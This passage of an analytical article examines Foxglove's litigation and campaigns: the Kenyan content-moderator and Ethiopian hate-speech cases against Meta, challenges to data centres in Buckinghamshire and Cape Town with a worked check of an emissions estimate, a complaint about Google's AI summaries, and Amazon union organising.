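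In a separate judgment that day, the same judges set aside Ongaya's orders of June 2023. They said he had made final decisions at a preliminary stage. Muthoni (2024) reported in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* that the orders had no end date and that the judges thought it unfair to impose them before the companies had put their case. The moderators lost their interim protection, and whether Meta employed them was again a question for trial. Foxglove's *Big win in Kenya!* called the first judgment a "big victory" and did not mention the second.

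### The medical evidence and the $1.6 billion claim

Sama opposed the 2023 orders partly by arguing that the moderators had produced only one medical report, for a case of insomnia. In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed much more medical evidence. Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had examined 140 of the moderators, about three quarters of the group, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. He found that many still showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and major depression about a year after they had stopped moderating. CNN's *Facebook inflicted ‘lifelong trauma’ on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (2024) reported that more than 140 had been diagnosed with PTSD and other conditions.

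The moderators describe flashbacks, panic attacks and nightmares about particular posts. One told the court that on his first day he watched a video of militants killing five men with machetes.

Kanyanya's reports are good evidence that many of the moderators were ill, but weaker evidence that the work was the cause. The moderators had also lost their jobs, and some were migrants at risk of having to leave Kenya, which could also cause depression or anxiety. A comparison with people who had lost similar jobs without seeing violent material would help to separate these effects from those of the work, though flashbacks to particular posts suggest that the work contributed. The companies have not yet challenged the findings at trial. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say they had professionals on site to look after moderators' mental health. In the United States, Facebook agreed in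 2020 to pay $52 million to moderators who had sued over similar material.

The Nairobi moderators are reported to be seeking $1.6 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the court record. That would be more than $8 million each, whereas Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that they wanted damages of one million shillings each, or about $7,000. The petition claims damages under several headings, so the lawyer's figure may not be the full amount, but the gap is more than a thousandfold. Nairobi News' *43 sacked Facebook moderators sue Meta in Kenya* gave the same $1.6 billion in 2023 as the size of a fund sought in the Ethiopian case, and later reports may have confused the two cases.

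Nderi was due to give rulings in both moderators' cases on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them without setting a new date. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) quotes one moderator, Naftali Wambalo, complaining of delay in the "hearing and determination" of the petition, which suggests that the rulings would not have been final judgments. The moderators said they might ask the chief justice to intervene. By November 2026 they still had no compensation. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that Mutemi now runs, was calling for payments to the workers and an investigation of the companies.

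### Facebook and the war in Ethiopia

Two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that works to enforce the constitution, sued with them. Sama is not a defendant. The claim concerns the 2020 to 2022 war between Ethiopia's government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF).

Meareg's father, Meareg Amare, was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in Ethiopia's Amhara region. *Constitutional Petition* (Meareg and Tekle, 2022) says that on 9 October 2021 a Facebook page with 50,000 followers posted his photograph, identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of abuses. A second post the next day accused him of helping the TPLF and named the neighbourhood where he had a house. His son began reporting the posts to Facebook on 14 October. On 3 November armed men followed the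 professor home from the university and shot him dead. Eight days later Facebook told his son that it had removed the first post for breaking its rules, but the post was still online in December 2022.

The claimants say Facebook contributed to the killing in four steps:

1. Since 2018 Facebook has ranked posts partly by "meaningful social interactions", a measure that favours posts likely to attract comments, shares and reactions.
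2. Hateful posts attract plenty of these, so Facebook shows them to more people and gives users a reason to write more of them.
3. Meta's software fails to detect hate speech in local languages, and its moderators cover only three of Ethiopia's 85, so such posts stay up even after users report them.
4. Some of the people who see the posts act on them.

The evidence for the third step is strong. If the dates in the petition are right, Meta had almost three weeks to remove a post it later agreed had broken its rules. The claimants also point out that within hours of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Meta changed its ranking to slow the spread of dangerous posts. They say it did not take all of these measures in Ethiopia, and call that discrimination.

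The second step is harder to show for this post. It had 135 likes, 40 comments and 11 shares, which is modest for a page of that size. These counts also don't show how many people saw the post through Facebook's recommendations.

The last step, from the posts to the killing, is the hardest to prove. The attackers called the professor "junta", a word that commenters had used under the first post. But it was a common insult for supposed TPLF supporters and appears in several unrelated posts in the petition. The attackers wore the uniforms of a regional security force and could have learned about him in other ways. The claimants call his death a "direct result" of Facebook posts, but elsewhere in the petition they say only that he "would likely still be alive" with adequate moderation.

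Tekle's claim has a closer connection to Kenya. He moved there in 2015 to investigate abuses in Ethiopia for Amnesty International. He says that more than thirty hateful posts targeted him between May 2020 and February 2021, that he saw them in Kenya, and that he can no longer safely visit his family in Ethiopia.

The claimants want damages or, alternatively, a victims' fund of 250 billion shillings (about $2 billion when they filed). They ask for another 50 billion shillings for users in Kenya who saw sponsored hateful posts on Facebook. They also want an apology and changes to how Facebook works. Meta would have 14 days to stop recommending hateful posts, 30 days to show that it had enough moderators who speak the region's languages, and 60 days to train its systems to detect hate speech in every local language. A court could order all this, but the 60-day deadline looks unrealistic because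 there are dozens of languages, some with little written material to train on.

Meta again argued that a Kenyan court could not hear the claim. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, reports that Meta also argued that the dispute was contractual and belonged in an American court under Facebook's terms of service. Meta says publicly that it invests heavily in moderation and works with local partners to find harmful posts.

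In April 2025 the High Court rejected Meta's objections because Facebook had a moderation centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed. Meta had told the court that Sama stopped the moderation work in March 2023, so people harmed by later posts may not be able to rely on the same ground. The court also found the case's questions important enough for the chief justice to appoint a bench of several judges. Meta's lawyers sought to appeal, according to Scoop's *Addressing Hate Speech And Incitement*. Foxglove's *Court says our case challenging Facebook’s algorithm spreading death and hate speech* (2025) accurately said the ruling allowed the case to continue.

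The claimants have since applied to add new evidence, and the High Court scheduled a hearing on Meta's objections for 12 November 2026. The main allegations have still not gone to trial.

### The Kenyan government and a new claim

Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has sided with the companies. In November 2024, two months after the moderators' victory on jurisdiction, it proposed the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which would make an outsourcing firm responsible for any claim by its employees over their contracts. Workers could still sue Sama but not Meta, according to *Kenya*, an analysis by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies. The bill would write into law the argument about employment that Meta had made in court.

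Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, said outsourcing companies had asked for the change and that the industry could one day employ millions of Kenyans. In December 2024 President William Ruto told Sama's representative at a public meeting that the law had changed and "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) report in *Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech* that Sama had taken its legal problem to the president. Meta has denied lobbying for the bill. Mutemi is challenging it in court, arguing that the public had no say in it.

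SOMO cites a media investigation that found Meta's moderation work had moved to Ghana. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended another contract. Sama's country head called such changes normal in the industry, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

Muthoni (2026) reported in August, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, that thirty former workers had brought a new claim against Meta and Sama. Much of their work was labelling images and video to train AI, including footage from Meta's smart glasses. They say much of the material was sexual or violent, and that Sama threatened staff and then made them redundant after details of the project leaked. They want the court to cancel their non-disclosure agreements and award them 100 million shillings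 each. Their lawyer is Lawrence Kiptanui, and Muthoni does not mention any involvement by Foxglove.

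## Data centres, market power and Amazon, 2024 to 2026

Most of Foxglove's early cases were about one use of technology, such as a visa tool or a health data contract. From 2024 its work also dealt with the size of the largest technology companies and with their data centres. It supported a union at an Amazon warehouse, complained to competition authorities about Google and, from August 2025, challenged plans for hyperscale data centres.

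Planners measure data centres, which are very large buildings full of computer servers, by the most power they can draw. According to *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), the UK's data centres total about 2 gigawatts (GW), and the government thinks the country will need about 6GW by 2030. Foxglove (2025) pointed out that some planned sites could draw more than 1GW each, compared with peak demand of 30GW for the whole of Britain that August.

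### The Buckinghamshire data centre

The developer Greystoke wants to build a 90-megawatt data centre at Woodlands Park, a former landfill site in Buckinghamshire's green belt, where planning rules restrict building. The council refused permission in June 2024. Greystoke appealed, and the housing secretary, Angela Rayner, took over the decision and approved the project on 9 July 2025, according to Jones Day (2025). Foxglove and the environmental charity Global Action Plan applied for judicial review that August.

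Their case concerned environmental impact assessment, the detailed study that a developer must carry out if a project is likely to have significant effects on the environment. Officials first decide whether a project needs one, a step called screening. They may take account of measures that would reduce the harm, such as a promise to use renewable energy. The law firm Gowling WLG explained that the government had relied on such measures to rule out a full assessment, although no planning condition or binding agreement required anyone to carry them out.

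In January 2026, days before a High Court hearing, the government admitted a "serious logical error" and accepted that the court should quash the permission. According to Global Action Plan, the government's lawyers said it had failed to hold Greystoke, the developer, and the future operator to their climate commitments. Greystoke continued to contest the claim, so the judge allowed it to proceed. In April Greystoke also conceded, accepting that a contract with the council would have to make the measures binding, according to Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026).

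Gowling WLG had expected the court to quash the permission and ministers to then refuse the project, which would have set Greystoke back two years or more. Foxglove did not say in its April announcement that the permission had been quashed. Oliver Hayes of Global Action Plan said local people were "still having to tolerate being neighbours with Big Tech", which suggests that the data centre can go ahead on stricter terms.

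Foxglove said the outcome "establishes the precedent" that developers' environmental promises must be enforceable, but it was a concession and does not bind any court. It may still change what developers do, because Gowling WLG advised them to assume that a hyperscale site needs a full assessment and to make their promises legally binding before the decision. But a binding promise does not make a data centre use less electricity. Many operators meet their climate targets through contracts to buy renewable power, and Clark and colleagues note that some studies cast doubt on whether these contracts reduce emissions.

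Foxglove has also lobbied councils directly. In February 2026 Edinburgh's councillors unanimously rejected an AI data centre at South Gyle after a campaign that used Foxglove's research, according to Foxglove's *What happened in Cape Town this week*.

### The ExxonMobil estimate

In August 2026 Foxglove estimated that two planned data centres, Wapseys Wood in Buckinghamshire and Quest Park in Bedfordshire, would together emit more than 4.5 million tonnes of carbon a year. ExxonMobil's UK operations emitted about 3.9 million tonnes in 2023, according to Foxglove's *Just two new data centres will pump out more planet-heating carbon emissions* (2026).

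Both developers plan to build their own gas power stations because of the long wait for a grid connection. About 315 data centres are in the queue, with requests totalling 73GW. Foxglove calls this almost twice the country's winter peak, though it is about 1.6 times the February 2026 peak of 45GW cited by Computer Weekly.

The estimate depends on four numbers:

emissions = power capacity × share of capacity in use × hours in the year × carbon per unit of electricity

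Foxglove gave the capacity as 1.3GW. Running at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year, the sites would use 11.4 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). Dividing 4.5 million tonnes by that gives about 395 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, which is normal for an efficient gas power station. So the total fits two sites running flat out all year on gas alone. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

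| Assumption | Emissions (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Foxglove's estimate | 4.5 |
| Capacity of 1.27GW to 1.35GW | 4.4 to 4.7 |
| 87% of capacity in use | 3.9 |
| 70% of capacity in use | 3.2 |
| Grid electricity at 140 grams per kWh | 1.6 |
| Grid electricity at 98 grams per kWh | 1.1 |

Foxglove's 1.3GW figure appears to mix two measures of capacity, but this makes little difference. Questpit Limited's *Request for a direction under section 35 of the Planning Act 2008* (2026) describes Quest Park as a 1GW campus, with 720MW for the computers and the rest for cooling and other equipment. The 300MW for Wapseys Wood covers the computers alone, according to Slough Holdings UK Limited's *Section 35 Direction* (2026). That site's turbines would generate between 270MW and 350MW, so using their output instead would still give a combined total close to 1.3GW.

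Midlane (2026), in *Two UK Datacentres Will ‘Produce More Emissions Than ExxonMobil’*, reported that a government spokesperson called the figures "misleading" because they were based on both sites running at full demand from day one. Tom Hegarty, Foxglove's head of communications, replied that this was standard practice in the industry. O'Malley (2026), who criticises alarming data centre stories in *The Guardian’s data centre reporting is needlessly hysterical*, also thought full load a fair assumption for another site, given the likely demand for AI. However, new data centres usually fill up over several years, and below about 87% of capacity the two sites would emit less than ExxonMobil's UK operations.

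The source of the electricity matters most. The developer of the East Havering campus in London used the 140-gram figure for grid power. The 98-gram figure comes from a 1GW project at Elsham in Lincolnshire, whose developer forecast emissions of 857,254 tonnes a year. On similar grid power, the two sites would emit between a quarter and just over a third of Foxglove's estimate, even at full load.

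Quest Park's developer has signed up for a grid connection, but it will initially supply only 200MW, and not until October 2034. If the grid supplied that 200MW at 140 grams and gas supplied the rest, the two sites would emit about 4.05 million tonnes at full load, still more than ExxonMobil. The developer at Wapseys Wood describes its gas plant as "decarbonisation-ready", meaning that the owner could later convert it to a cleaner process, though this does not oblige anyone to do so.

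Foxglove's comparison with ExxonMobil counts emissions from the company's UK operations but leaves out the larger share from customers burning its petrol, diesel and jet fuel. ExxonMobil's refinery at Fawley, near Southampton, can process about 270,000 barrels of oil a day, and burning that much every day would emit roughly 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The two data centres would emit about as much as ExxonMobil's UK operations, but far less than the burning of its fuel.

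In *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, research published with Foxglove, the climate news site Carbon Brief calculated that 20GW of UK data centres would emit 3.4 million tonnes of CO2 a year if gas supplied 5% of their electricity and 68.1 million if it supplied 95%. Carbon Brief put the higher figure at up to 20% of the UK's projected emissions in 2035. The government had put emissions from AI alone at under 0.05%.

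### The case for building

Ministers say data centres underpin almost all economic activity and that the UK needs more of them to benefit from AI. Local authorities in England must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres. Since January 2026 developers have also been able to ask for a minister, rather than the council, to decide their applications. Both gas-powered sites now qualify to have a minister decide, which does not amount to planning permission. Foxglove says this process deprives local people of a say, and has petitioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to refuse any data centre that plans its own gas power station.

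In October 2026 the government published a voluntary Data Centre Covenant, which offers faster grid connections to important projects that meet environmental and community tests. Clark and colleagues report that "exceptionally strategic" projects may run on their own gas turbines while they wait to be connected. Ministers have therefore moved away from what the petition asks for.

Questpit says Quest Park and its power station would cost about £9.3 billion, create between 710 and 1,145 permanent jobs on site and add £46 million to £73 million a year to the economy. Wapseys Wood's developer says its data centres would cost £2 billion and create about 400 jobs. Both projects would create few jobs for the money because data centres are highly automated.

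The direct benefits also look small next to the emissions. Running at full power on gas, Quest Park alone would emit about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon a year, which works out to £13 to £21 of direct economic output per tonne. When the government appraises its own policies, it values the harm from each tonne at more than £200.

A better argument for building data centres is based on what people do with the computing. Questpit cites an estimate that AI could add an average of £47 billion a year to the UK economy over a decade. But that figure depends on the whole country adopting AI, and British companies can already use data centres abroad. The estimate supports having enough computing power somewhere, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a particular campus should run on gas.

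### Cape Town

Foxglove's second data centre case is in South Africa. Equinix, an American company that runs more than 260 data centres, bought land at King Air Industria, an industrial park near Cape Town's airport. The landowner, Atterbury Property, applied to rezone it for two data centres. Foxglove objected together with the Housing Assembly, a movement of people from informal settlements and poor housing in the Western Cape. On 14 July 2026 the city's planning tribunal approved the application by four votes to one.

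The two groups lodged an appeal on 6 August, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), and Foxglove announced it in September. Their lawyers argue that the tribunal did not know how much water or electricity the site would use, what backup generators it would need or how noisy and polluting it would be. They also say the city failed to consult nearby communities properly. In *Foxglove and housing campaigners appeal against Cape Town hyperscale data centre*, Hegarty (2026) wrote that Equinix was refusing to provide even basic information.

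Equinix says the site is a long-term "land bank" that it has no immediate plans to develop, and promises to be open about any project it pursues. A company can't give exact figures for a building it has not designed. The developer told the appeal panel that questions such as water demand should wait until it submitted a site plan.

Kimal Daniel Harvey, the groups' attorney, replied that at this later stage an official could approve the plan without notifying the public, and nobody would have a right to object or appeal. If he is right, rezoning is the public's only guaranteed chance to challenge the project, and the tribunal needed at least a realistic range for the project's power and water use. The argument resembles the one in Buckinghamshire, where ministers also granted approval before anyone had settled how to control the environmental harm.

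The appeal has suspended the rezoning. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that a panel heard the appeal in private on 2 December 2026 and will make a recommendation to the mayor, who then has 90 days to decide. The losing side can ask a court to review the mayor's decision. The city is also drafting guidelines for large data centres.

### Google's AI summaries

In mid-2025 Foxglove complained to the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. It made the complaint with the Independent Publishers Alliance and the Movement for an Open Web, a group of publishers and advertisers.

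Google draws on publishers' articles to write the summaries. Readers who find their answer there have less reason to visit the article, so the publisher loses advertising and subscriptions. Publishers could keep their text out of the summaries only by leaving Google's search results or giving up the ordinary preview text that attracts clicks. Because Google handles more than 90% of UK searches, they could not refuse these terms as they could a small search engine's. The complainants called this an abuse of Google's dominance and asked for urgent measures to prevent lasting harm to independent news.

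Some evidence supports the claim about lost readers. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without. The summaries appear more often for some kinds of questions, so they may not account for the whole difference.

Google replied that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day and that AI features lead people to ask more questions, giving sites new chances to attract readers. It said claims about falling traffic often relied on incomplete data and that a site can lose visitors for many reasons, including seasonal demand.

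The CMA had begun investigating Google's position in search before the complaint. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status", which allows the CMA to set rules for the company's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed that publishers should be able to keep their work out of AI summaries while still appearing in search results. Google said it was exploring ways to offer that choice. The proposal would address the complaint about choice, but would not by itself make Google pay for the articles it uses. The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google was using publishers' work on unfair terms.

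### Crider and the argument for breaking up technology companies

Crider moved to this subject full time when she stepped back from Foxglove. According to Foxglove, she now studies how to reshape digital markets and advises philanthropic organisations on tackling market concentration. Foxglove's *Areas of Work* argues that the largest technology companies have more power than many states and use it to exploit workers, neglect users' safety and resist regulation. Foxglove wants governments to stop these companies from buying competitors and to break up those that have grown too big for democracies to control.

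Foxglove's cases help explain the appeal of this approach. A successful claim can end one practice, but the company is still large enough to move the work elsewhere, as Meta did when it replaced its contractor in Nairobi. It can also afford to spend years contesting whether a court can hear the case. A smaller company would have less money for lawyers and lobbyists, and its users and suppliers would have more alternatives.

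But a break-up would not remove the incentives behind many of the harms. Smaller social networks would still compete for attention, perhaps by promoting even more provocative posts. They could also hire the same outsourcing firms and have less to spend on moderators who speak Amharic or Tigrinya. A break-up would also do little about data centres. Greystoke, Equinix and the developers of the two gas-powered sites are not among the technology giants that Foxglove wants to break up, and smaller AI companies would need computing power too. Rules on moderation, working conditions and emissions address these problems more directly, although very large companies are better able to weaken such rules.

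Courts have also been reluctant to order break-ups. In August 2024 an American judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had started to compete with Google. Instead, he ordered it to share some search data with rivals.

### Amazon warehouse workers

Foxglove's work on Amazon centred on a warehouse in Coventry, where the GMB union wanted the company to recognise it and negotiate over pay. In 2024 Foxglove supported GMB members in a legal claim that Amazon had unlawfully pressed staff to leave the union. One complaint was that QR codes displayed in the warehouse generated an email asking GMB to cancel the worker's membership. Amazon said its employees were free to join a union or not and that it preferred to deal with them directly.

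The workers voted on recognition that July, and GMB lost by 28 votes, with 49.5% in favour. Amazon did not have to negotiate with the union, and the law barred GMB from applying again for the same group of workers for three years.
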